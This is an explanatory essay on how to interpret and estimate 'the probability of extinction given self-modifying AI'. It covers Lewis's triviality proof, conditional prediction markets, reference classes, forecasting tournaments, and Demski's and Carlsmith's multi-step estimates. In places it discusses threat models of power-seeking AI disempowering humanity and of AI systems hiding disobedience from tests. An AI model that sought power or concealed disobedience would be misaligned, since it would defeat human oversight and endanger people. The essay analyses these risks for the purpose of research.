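"The chance of extinction given the AI is 10%" sounds like "there is a 10% chance that if somebody builds the AI, humans will go extinct". The second sentence seems to give a probability to a proposition, something that is either true or false. In 1976 David Lewis proved that, in general, no proposition has a probability that always equals P(E | A), though philosophers including Robert Stalnaker had once hoped to find one.

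The simplest candidate is "either nobody builds the AI or humans go extinct", but its probability can be much higher than P(E | A). In the earlier example with 1,000 futures, 400 contain the AI, and 40 of those end in extinction. The candidate is true in those 40 futures and in the 600 without the AI, so its probability is 64%, while P(E | A) is 10%.

Lewis's proof applies to any proposition C that might be claimed to always have the same probability as E given A, whatever a person believes or later learns.

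1. If the person learned that humans go extinct, only futures with extinction would remain. P(E | A) would be 1, so C would have probability 1.
2. If they learned that humans don't go extinct, P(E | A) would be 0, so C would have probability 0.
3. Before they learn either, the probability of C is the average of these two values, weighted by how likely each piece of news is. That gives 1 × P(E) + 0 × P(not E), which is just P(E).

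So P(E | A) would have to equal P(E). In the example, 10% would have to equal 6%. C can exist only for people who think the AI makes no difference to the chance of extinction. (Nobody could actually learn that humans had gone extinct, but the proof needs only the calculation. It also assumes that the AI might exist with or without extinction, so that P(A) stays above zero in both steps.)

Hájek later gave an argument that doesn't involve learning anything. With 1,000 equally likely futures, the probability of any proposition is a whole number of thousandths. But if 401 of those futures contain the AI and 40 of those 401 end in extinction, P(E | A) is 40/401, or about 9.975%, which can't be the probability of any proposition.

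Lewis's result doesn't change P(E | A), which is still 40 divided by 400, but it undermines the idea that P(E | A) measures confidence in some hidden fact about what the AI would do. Such facts may exist and have probabilities, but those probabilities can differ from P(E | A). In the regulation example, suppose that in every future there is a fact about whether the AI would cause extinction if somebody built it. It would in 105 of the futures with the AI and 45 of those without it, so the probability that it would is 15%, while P(E | A) is 21%.

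Some philosophers avoid the result by letting the meaning of an "if" sentence depend on the beliefs of the person using it. Others represent the sentence by something more complicated than a set of possibilities. This might be necessary because a bet on extinction given the AI can be won, lost, or refunded if nobody builds the AI, while a bet on an ordinary proposition can only be won or lost.

### Do conditional prediction markets measure effects?

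Traders make bets of this kind in conditional prediction markets. In an ordinary prediction market, they buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and a price of 12 cents suggests that together they give it a 12% chance. A conditional market also returns everyone's money if a stated condition isn't met. Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use such markets to make decisions, and he later called governing this way "futarchy". A government could compare the price of "disaster, if we allow the AI" with that of "disaster, if we ban it", as long as the disaster would leave people alive to collect their winnings.

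Dynomight objects that these prices reflect what traders would conclude from learning that the condition is true. In a market on nuclear war if Donald Trump orders the American military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, traders would consider the danger of direct combat with Russia. But they would also reason that a president who gave this order might be inclined to take other risks, and the price would include those as well. With the same probabilities as in the regulation example, traders who didn't know whether governments would regulate AI should pay 21 cents for a contract on disaster, although an independent choice to build the AI leads to disaster only 15% of the time. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same objection earlier, using an imaginary market on the 2016 American election that leads a society to the wrong decision.

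Dynomight argues that promising to do whatever the market recommends doesn't solve the problem either, even though the decision then reveals nothing about the person in charge. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel the other market. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader who expects B's type to be revealed before the organisers choose should pay more for B. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. If it always lands heads, the contract will pay $1.

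Changing the payouts can't fix this as long as a low price cancels the bet and the trader gets the stake back. Two traders who agree about every case in which the bet goes ahead would bid the same amount, even if they disagree about the cases in which it is canceled and hold different beliefs about the coin.

Bolton Bailey tested the example with a real market and revealed the nature of coin B a day before closing. According to Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders bid B far above A even though they all knew A was more likely to land heads. The prices were right by the time the market closed.

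Hanson accepts that the early prices were badly biased, but he considers the flaw minor because it arises only when new information appears after traders set a price and before somebody decides. In *Decision Selection Bias* he recommends letting insiders trade and announcing exactly when the decision will happen, so that the prices reflect whatever the decision-maker knows. This works in the regulation example. If everybody knows whether strong regulation is in force, the price is either 5 or 25 cents, and either way it is also the correct probability for someone deciding to build the AI.

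Dynomight's next version had no safe moment. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers reveal the nature of coin B. Either is equally likely to come first, so a trader who expects B to stay more expensive than A until then should value it at a price p that satisfies:

p = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41 × p)

The last term is the refund if B turns out to always land tails. The solution is about 74 cents, so the organisers might well flip the worse coin. Hanson agrees that this price is also biased. He would open a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option. That seems workable for a board that votes on a fixed date, but harder for an AI company, which makes many small decisions over several years and has commercial reasons to keep its staff from trading on what they know.

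Random decisions are a more reliable solution. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the action with the best forecast can reward dishonest forecasts, and that giving every action some chance of being chosen can restore the incentive to be honest. The payments also have to change, according to the summary of earlier proofs in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026). For example, if an action with a 5% chance of being chosen is selected, the payments for forecasts about it have to be multiplied by 20.

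With a dangerous AI, this would mean occasionally building a system that the traders expect to cause a disaster. Hanson suggests a milder version, in which the organisation randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, but the estimates of what happens with one may still be biased. If the proposed change is to build the AI, Kruel's question is about one of these possibly biased estimates.

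### Forecasts that depend on our own choices

Orseau told Kruel that the risk depends on whether people do safety research first. If somebody built a human-level AGI today, he thought people probably wouldn't be ready and might, in their excitement, take serious risks such as letting it drive a tank. If researchers instead demonstrated a weaker system first and convinced most of their colleagues that it would grow to human level, he presumed that people would think hard about the consequences. He expected the risk of extinction to be pretty low as long as people took it seriously.

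Orseau's answer, unlike a single percentage, gives people something to do. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the "probability of doom" a badly misleading concept for this reason. He believes some of the choices open to humanity lead almost inevitably to doom, while others make it extremely unlikely. The term began to frustrate him as he kept hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own choices couldn't change the outcome. The objection that humans will be transformed whatever anyone does encourages a similar fatalism.

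In the regulation example, extinction follows the AI in 105 of the 1,000 futures, so an outsider would put the chance of this at 10.5%. That figure averages over whether the government regulates, so it is no use to a government making that decision. If the government regulates, the chance is 20% × 5%, or 1%. If it doesn't, the chance is 80% × 25%, or 20%. A minister who quotes 10.5% as the danger the country faces is treating the government's own decision as something outside its control.

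This is a good objection to how people use the number, but it doesn't show that the number is undefined. The outsider's 10.5% is a good forecast for someone who has no influence over the government. Nielsen's claim about choices also relies on probability, since "extremely unlikely" describes the chance of doom if people choose well.

Suppose that the chief executive of the only company able to build the AI is deciding whether to do it. To apply the ratio formula, she needs P(A), which is now the probability that she will decide to build it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that she should not assign this probability while she is making up her mind, which Levi sums up by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction.

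Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a bet to argue that a probability for one's own act is useless for deciding. Suppose the executive would rather not build the AI, and somebody offers her a bet that pays $100 if she doesn't. She should be willing to pay any price up to $100, because she can guarantee that she wins. If the price she would pay measures her credence, she is already certain that she won't build the AI. But then building it is no longer a serious possibility for her, and she has nothing left to decide. Levi doesn't claim that having such a probability is incoherent in itself, and he allows people to predict their own behaviour when they aren't deliberating about it.

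In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz replies that when an offer to bet affects what someone will do, the price they would pay is no longer a good measure of their belief, though they may still have the belief. James Joyce goes further and argues that the executive can see herself as the cause of her decision only if she has beliefs about it. On his account, her confidence that she will build the AI rises and falls as she weighs the reasons, and it is self-fulfilling because she decides by becoming certain. He agrees with Levi that she must never count "I will probably do it" as a reason to do it.

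Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that this disagreement is largely about words. Joyce counts an intention as a special kind of belief, while Levi's side does not. Joyce himself holds that a deliberating person may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, and Liu and Price take this to be the main point of Levi's side.

This applies to the regulation example if the executive doesn't know whether strong regulation is coming. If she regards the decision as entirely hers, she shouldn't treat her inclination to build the AI as a sign that there will be no regulation. She keeps the chance of regulation at 50%, so her probability of extinction given the AI is 15%, the same as P(E | do(A)). A journalist who hears that she has built it should say 21%.

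Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects Levi's thesis and points out that it would cause trouble for the ratio formula. If the executive has no P(A) while she is deciding, the formula gives her no value for P(E | A). As with Joe's coin, though, she may be able to judge the conditional probability directly, and Liu and Price note that the philosopher Frank Ramsey allowed for this in 1929. She can also calculate P(E | do(A)) without P(A), using only the chance of regulation and the danger with and without it. So even if Levi is right, she can still work out how dangerous building the AI would be.

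Hardly any of the people Kruel wrote to were in her position. Even Legg, who had co-founded an AI company, controlled only a small part of what would determine whether anybody created the AI. He could estimate the probability of the rest as an outsider would.

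## What evidence could fix the number?

Which evidence is relevant to estimating P(extinction | self-modifying AI) depends on what the probability measures. Kruel asked for credences, but an outsider who reads that a famous researcher gives a 10% chance of extinction may mistake that number for a fact about AI, as a death rate is a fact about a disease.

### What could the probability measure?

The number could be a frequency, the share of similar cases in which something happens. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), describes how John Graunt used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six. Anyone could check his figure against the same records. There are no such records for the stronger readings of "self-modifying AI", because nobody has built a system that fits them. Counting extinctions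 in a thousand imagined reruns of history wouldn't produce any data.

The probability could also be a propensity, a physical tendency of a particular set-up. A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), regardless of what anyone believes. A set-up can have a propensity the first time it exists. Physicists with a well-tested theory might calculate the decay rate of a new isotope before any of it has decayed. Perhaps an AI laboratory, its competitors and the governments around them together have some propensity to cause extinction, but nobody has a comparable theory for calculating it.

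A third possibility is that the probability measures how strongly the available evidence supports a claim. This can apply to first-time events, just as detectives can ask how strongly the evidence points to each suspect in a crime that happened only once. The difficulty is finding a rule that turns evidence into a number. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked on this for years without settling it. Suppose there are three new technologies, each either safe or unsafe. If all eight combinations are equally likely, learning that the first technology is safe leaves the chance that the third is safe at 1/2. Carnap instead gave equal weight to the four possible totals (none safe, one, two or three) and divided each weight equally among the combinations with that total. Under his rule, learning that the first is safe raises the chance that the third is safe to 2/3. Both rules obey the axioms of probability.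 Carnap's rule allows people to learn from experience, but so do infinitely many others that give different numbers.

Credence has the fewest requirements. Any event can have one, as long as somebody has an opinion about it that fits with their other opinions. This is also its weakness, because, as the encyclopedia points out, a person could be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe without breaking any rule of probability. Frank Ramsey wanted a stricter standard, but his again requires a frequency. If someone tends to conclude that yellow toadstools are unwholesome, he thought, their best credence about the next one is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome.

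### The reference-class problem

A yellow toadstool may also be small or grow under oaks, and the proportion of poisonous toadstools may differ in each of these groups. The group used to calculate a frequency is called the reference class. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that choosing this class is a problem for every interpretation of probability that could guide a decision, although philosophers had usually treated it as a problem only for frequency interpretations.

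A propensity belongs to a type of set-up, so someone has to specify which features define the type. On Carnap's approach, how strongly evidence supports a claim depends on the language used to describe the evidence. A person who wants their credences to match frequencies has to choose which frequencies to match. Someone who accepts any consistent credence can avoid these choices, but Hájek objects that this leaves unclear why anyone should act on the number. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that calling a probability a credence doesn't solve anything until we know which objective considerations should constrain it.

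Hájek partly solves the reference class problem by treating conditional probability as basic and putting the reference class after the bar. P(extinction | a new technology) and P(extinction | a more capable competitor) are then different quantities, so they can have different values without contradiction. He concedes that this leaves open which one to rely on.

One possible reference class for self-modifying AI is new technologies, none of which has ended humanity. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after N successes in a row, the chance that the next attempt fails is 1/(N + 2). By this rule, if we count 100 major technologies, the chance that the next one kills everyone is about 1%. If we count 10,000 inventions, it is about 0.01%. Historical evidence doesn't determine which count is right, since the steam engine could be counted as one technology or fifty.

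Species that meet a more capable competitor, often humans, are a more worrying reference class. Most of the species that humans have encountered still exist, and some, such as rats and pigeons, have benefited from us. But if we count only other human species, such as the Neanderthals, all of them are extinct, although researchers dispute how much our ancestors contributed.

Every prediction of human extinction whose date has passed was wrong, but this record supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because survivors would see it even if the predictions had been quite good. If 1,000 inhabited planets each faced ten predictions of extinction, and each prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, people would survive all ten on about 107 planets (these figures are invented, like those in the examples below). Historians on each of those planets could truthfully report that all ten predictions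 had failed.

A reference class is more useful if its members share the causes that matter, so the Cosmos Institute essay goes a little too far when it says there is no principled way to choose between descriptions of this kind. But each of these three classes lacks an important cause. Earlier technologies had no goals of their own, the Neanderthals didn't design their competitors, and predictions of doom have little in common apart from their conclusion. More cases would help with some reference class problems, but extinction is always an individual case. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can't solve the problem for an individual case, though they can keep it small for someone who makes many predictions at once, as an insurer does.

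### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a reliable model or personal judgement, but that none of these justifies an estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. They object to governments acting on such estimates, but not to their use in research or private decisions.

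Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of comparable past cases separates AI from other risks only in degree. An insurer's estimate of the risk of a car accident might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to forecast. In 2015, forecasters could have treated a Greek exit from the eurozone as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI far more unusual than that. They say that animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. On a strong reading of the condition, Kruel's question takes the development for granted, so a respondent has to estimate only the loss of control and what follows, which still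 have no close precedent.

A good model can make up for missing cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. A similar extrapolation would fail for AI. As the blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

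The remaining source of evidence is human judgement. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the reasons forecasters gave and found speculation about how an AI might behave, but no quantitative models of it.

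Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) replied that the essay misunderstands the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which probabilities are credences that people revise as they learn. But Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and ask why anyone else should believe those probabilities. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, answers that question more directly, arguing that numerical forecasts let us track who predicts AI progress accurately. However, skill at predicting AI progress may not carry over to predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor note that we wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land.

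One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers made a better objection, that uncertainty applies to both sides of the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about the probability of extinction with no reference class or tested model behind it. Their argument is a strong reason to think the estimates are badly grounded, but no reason to think the risk is low.

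*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) gives the example of rolling a die when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. From those sides, you might put the chance of a star at 1/3. But the three hidden sides could have anywhere from zero to three stars, so the true chance could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. Someone who hears only "1/3" can't tell that half the die is still hidden.

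### Would more evidence bring people together?

Astronomers who start with different opinions about asteroids end up with similar ones, because new observations keep correcting them. According to an argument published in 2026, opinions about unprecedented catastrophes won't converge in this way. On this view, the probabilities of such catastrophes are "non-canonical", meaning that reasonable people with different scientific frameworks will reach different values from the same evidence.

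The argument relies on Bayes' theorem, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds between two theories. Suppose one theory predicts that advanced AI will deceive and destroy people, and the other that institutions will keep it under control:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | pessimistic theory) / P(evidence | optimistic theory)

If both theories predict everything we have seen so far equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they started. One formal way to set the starting odds gives more weight to simpler theories, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses the theory. Each extra bit halves the weight. But the length depends on the programming language. In a language with built-in terms for deceptive machines, the pessimistic theory might be 5 bits shorter than its rival, which makes the odds 32 to 1 in its favour, or about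 97%. If the language had built-in terms for institutions instead, the pessimistic theory might be 5 bits longer, which lowers its probability to about 3%. Carnap's rules had a similar weakness, since their results depended on the language used to state the hypothesis.

Critics argue that people can predict the effects of AI without a precedent, using what they know about algorithms, economics and politics. They compare this to aliens whose planet has never had a meteor strike, but who could use physics to predict the result if they saw a moon-sized meteor approaching. The counterargument is that the aliens agree about the physics, whereas people who disagree about AI also disagree about what causes what. More data won't help them agree unless their theories predict different data. The same observation may even push them further apart. For example, an AI that finds many unknown software flaws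 could look like a weapon to one person and a way to repair the software to another.

There is some evidence that the dispute has this form. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts and differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. However, the study covers only one podcast's guests, and two people can accept the same facts even if one person's theory made those facts much more likely than the other's did.

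The argument's weakest assumption is that the fraction in Bayes' theorem will stay close to 1. Tests should give different results if training makes AI systems reliably obedient than if it teaches them to hide their disobedience, and researchers can run such tests long before any catastrophe. Suppose ten independent results are each twice as likely under the pessimistic theory. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024, so the person who started at 3% moves to 97% and the one who started at 97% moves to more than 99.99%. The choice of language can't prevent this, because a program of fixed length can translate between any two general-purpose languages, which puts a limit on how far apart the starting odds can be that doesn't grow as evidence accumulates. The original argument recommends that rival camps agree in advance on what an observable warning sign would mean, which is consistent with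 this.

A separate part of the argument extends the difficulty of confirming a permanent loss to computer simulations. No program could reliably identify the simulated futures in which humanity permanently loses its potential, because it would have to decide after a finite stretch of history, and humanity might recover later. Kruel's later question avoids this problem because it has a limit of 100 years.

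### Can anyone score the forecast or bet on it?

The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.01%. If humanity survives, they score 0.01 and 0.00000001. If it doesn't, the 10% forecast has the better score, but nobody is alive to calculate it. So whenever anyone can compare the scores, the lower forecast has the better one, even if the real risk was 50%. Survival is also only weak evidence for the lower forecast. It was 99.99% likely under that forecast and 90% likely under the other, so it changes the odds between them by a factor of only 1.11.

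Narayanan and Kapoor consider it hopeless to judge forecasters by their record on other rare events instead. They imagine two people who know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never reports a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the more accurate forecaster would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

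These numbers are so large mostly because the two people answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%, and their shared luck would cancel out. About 150,000 questions would then be enough with the logarithmic score, or about 1,500 if all of them were long shots of this kind. A determined organisation could run such a test and find out who was good at ordinary long shots, but extinction from AI may not resemble them.

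Another method, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers, so their forecasts can be scored without waiting for the event. Researchers have used it successfully to estimate the effects of Covid-19 policies. For extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasters will stay close to the medians from earlier tournaments, which would bring their answers closer together without adding any knowledge about the risk.

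Betting has the same problem as scoring, because a bet on extinction is worthless to the person who wins it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world had ended.

Nobody could collect on a bet after extinction, so a prepaid bet pays the pessimist first. A sceptic hands over $100 today, and the pessimist repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity is still here. Suppose the pessimist could otherwise borrow $100 at 3% a year and owe about $134 after ten years. With a 20% credence in extinction, the most they should agree to repay is 134/0.8, or about $168. But someone who borrows at 5% and gives extinction a 3% chance should also agree to $168. The amount therefore depends on both the person's credence and their need for cash, and the sceptic also has to trust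 them to pay. To measure P(extinction | self-modifying AI), the two would have to agree that the bet becomes an ordinary loan if nobody builds the AI.

Interest rates are a similar signal on a larger scale. If people thought there was a 1% chance of extinction each year, they would have less reason to save, and long-term rates after inflation should be about one percentage point higher. But people who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save, so a rise in rates could come from either belief. Low rates are more informative, because they suggest the investors who set them expect neither outcome soon. Those investors may not have thought much about either outcome, though, and their expectations cover extinction from every cause.

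### What if the argument is wrong?

Someone with no frequency to consult and no bet to observe may still have an argument that the risk is tiny. Toby Ord, together with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, pointed out that the argument's conclusion is not the probability they should end up with, because the argument may contain a mistake. If S means that the argument is sound, the total is:

P(E) = P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S)

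For P(E | A), the condition A goes after every bar. Suppose an argument gives a risk of one in a million, has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is flawed:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The total is about 0.01%, a hundred times the argument's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same possibility lowers estimates of near-certain extinction. If an argument puts the risk at 99%, but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk is only 10% if it is, the total is about 81%.

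The formula requires a number for the risk if the argument fails, and that number can't come from the argument itself. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters who allow for mistakes in their models can only guess. But even a rough guess can rule out some answers. If Monica Anderson rounded her 0.00%, she meant less than 0.005%. If she had allowed a 1% chance that her reasoning was mistaken, she would have had to put the risk in the event of a mistake below 0.5% to keep that answer.

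## Does breaking the question into steps make the answer more reliable?

Someone who has no idea how likely extinction is may still have opinions about the steps that could lead to it, such as whether an AI would have harmful goals and whether people could stop it. Several forecasters have estimated steps like these separately and multiplied the results. The multiplication is valid if each estimate assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, though estimating them this way is harder than it seems.

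### The chain rule

The ratio formula also gives the rule for combining steps. For three steps:

P(S₁ and S₂ and S₃) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂)

This is the chain rule, and it works for any number of steps. It doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each factor is conditional on the steps before it. To answer Kruel's question, a forecaster also has to condition every factor on the creation of the AI.

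People often multiply by the overall probability of a later step instead of its probability given the earlier steps. Suppose that two steps each happen in 300 of 1,000 futures (these figures are invented, like those in the examples below). Multiplying 0.3 by 0.3 gives 0.09. But if the second step happens in 80% of the futures that contain the first, both happen in 240 futures, and the right answer is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

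Ignoring the connection can also make the answer too high. Suppose a serious accident has a 30% chance of happening. If it frightened governments into acting, it might reduce the chance of a second, worse accident from 30% to 10%. The probability of both would then be 3%, whereas ignoring the connection would give 9%.

### Demski's five factors

Demski, who had complained about Kruel's wording, gave him a worked calculation anyway. He described a human-level AI that would probably cause extinction if five things were true of it:

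- It is autonomous, meaning that it has or forms long-term goals (0.1).
- It is not socialised (0.1).
- It works out how to use spare computing power on the internet (0.9).
- It has a goal that is very bad for humans (0.5).
- It has no equally capable peers (0.1).

The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00045, or 0.045%. Demski knew that this was a narrow scenario and that others could also end in extinction, so he rounded the figure up to 0.001, or 0.1%. More than half of his final answer therefore comes from scenarios he didn't describe.

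Demski's calculation originally contained an extra 0.1, which made the product 0.000045 and the rounded answer 0.0001. A LessWrong reader noticed the error, and correcting it raised the answer tenfold. Nobody could have caught the mistake from the final figure alone, because 0.01% looks about as plausible as 0.1%.

Demski wrote the factors as five separate probabilities, but his comments connect some of them. He thought that an AI might have many peers if it needed years of training, and that this would affect whether it was socialised. Learning that an AI is not socialised should then make it more likely that it is alone. If that raised the last factor from 0.1 to 0.5, the product would be five times as large. He also left out the probability of extinction given all five, which he called "quite high, though not 1". Including it would lower the product a little.

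The result was well below his earlier estimates, which bothered him. He had multiplied together factors that might reduce the risk, and he wondered whether he had found so many because he had been looking for them. No factor can be above 1, so adding another either lowers the product or leaves it unchanged.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, hacking or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He estimated the probability that six premises about these systems would all be true by 2070, with each estimate conditional on the earlier premises being true.

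| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
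| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. Modest changes are enough to do this, since raising the two 40% factors to 57% would alone double the total. Carlsmith's low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood.

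Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report, and twelve of the reviews are public. The reviewers' overall probability estimates range from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Splitting the question into steps didn't produce agreement among them.

Breaking the question into steps did show where Thorstad and Carlsmith disagreed. Thorstad gave the first and last premises slightly higher probabilities than Carlsmith. But he gave the third premise 0.1%, which is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's figure, and the fifth 0.5%, which is 80 times lower. One of his objections was that Carlsmith's report needed a better argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. He has since argued in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that none of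 the leading defences of this idea supports a version strong enough for the argument that AI will disempower humanity.

### Making the first premise the condition

Carlsmith's 5% includes the chance that nobody will be able to build these systems by 2070. Kruel's question takes the creation of the AI for granted, so a closer comparison puts Carlsmith's first premise after the bar. This means dividing the total by 65%, or simply leaving the first factor out:

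0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 7.9%

For some of the reviewers the change is much larger. The table multiplies each person's own factors.

| Forecaster | First premise | All premises | Given the first premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Neel Nanda, AI researcher | 65% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 10% | 1.7% | 17.1% |
| An anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

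(Wallace gave no figure for the last premise, so his row counts it as certain.)

Wallace and the software engineer have similarly low totals, but Wallace's is low mainly because he doubted that anyone would be able to build the systems in time. Given that they can, his probability of disaster is nearly seven times the engineer's and more than twice Carlsmith's.

This shortcut works only for premises at the start of the chain. Dividing the total by Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise would not give the probability of catastrophe given that premise, because learning that it is true could also change the probabilities of the first two. Dropping an earlier premise may also change the later probabilities. When Carlsmith left out the premise about incentives in a shorter version of his argument, he lowered the 40% to 35%, because people with weaker incentives are less likely to find a flawed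 system attractive.

Even 7.9% doesn't answer Kruel's question. Carlsmith's first premise requires only that building the systems is feasible, and the systems don't have to modify themselves. His outcome is humanity's permanent loss of power, which some humans could survive. The 2070 deadline also applies to the catastrophe, so if the systems became feasible in 2069, only a year would remain for the catastrophe to happen. Carlsmith notes that a later deadline would raise his figures.

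### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, thinks people shouldn't estimate probabilities this way at all. He calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. The Arbital wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each one, which multiplies to about 2%.

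By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination. According to Arbital, 2% might still have been a reasonable forecast in August. The mistake was more likely in the later factors. If Trump passed four difficult stages, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and his chance of passing each remaining stage should have been well above 50%.

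Forecasters can make this mistake even if they know the chain rule, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than experiencing one. In Carlsmith's argument, someone who considers the third premise very unlikely has to estimate the fifth while imagining that safe systems turned out to be hard to build and that unsafe ones then did a trillion dollars of damage, both of which would surprise them. They might need to give up their general confidence in engineers and governments as well as accept those two facts.

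People also avoid probabilities close to 100%. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, while ten steps at 95% multiply to 60%, so a cautious forecaster who rounds every 95% down to 80% reduces the answer by more than four fifths. A sceptic who wants a low answer can also get one by adding more steps.

A list may also include steps that aren't necessary. Silver's last stage was a possible fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. Carlsmith acknowledges that his premises have the same limitation. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that the second premise describes. The probability that all six premises are true is therefore a lower bound on the probability of this kind of catastrophe.

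The Trump forecast is a single case that a critic chose because it went wrong. It shows how multiplying steps can mislead a good forecaster, but not how often this happens. To find out, we would need to compare many such calculations with what actually happened, and we have no outcomes to check for calculations about extinction.

### Does disaster need many failures, or survival many successes?

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*, objected to the structure of the argument as well as the numbers. Carlsmith's argument lists things that all have to go wrong before humanity loses power. Soares thought it should instead list things that all have to go right for humanity to survive. He replaced the six premises with three, giving the first 85% and the other two 95% each, which multiplies to about 77%.

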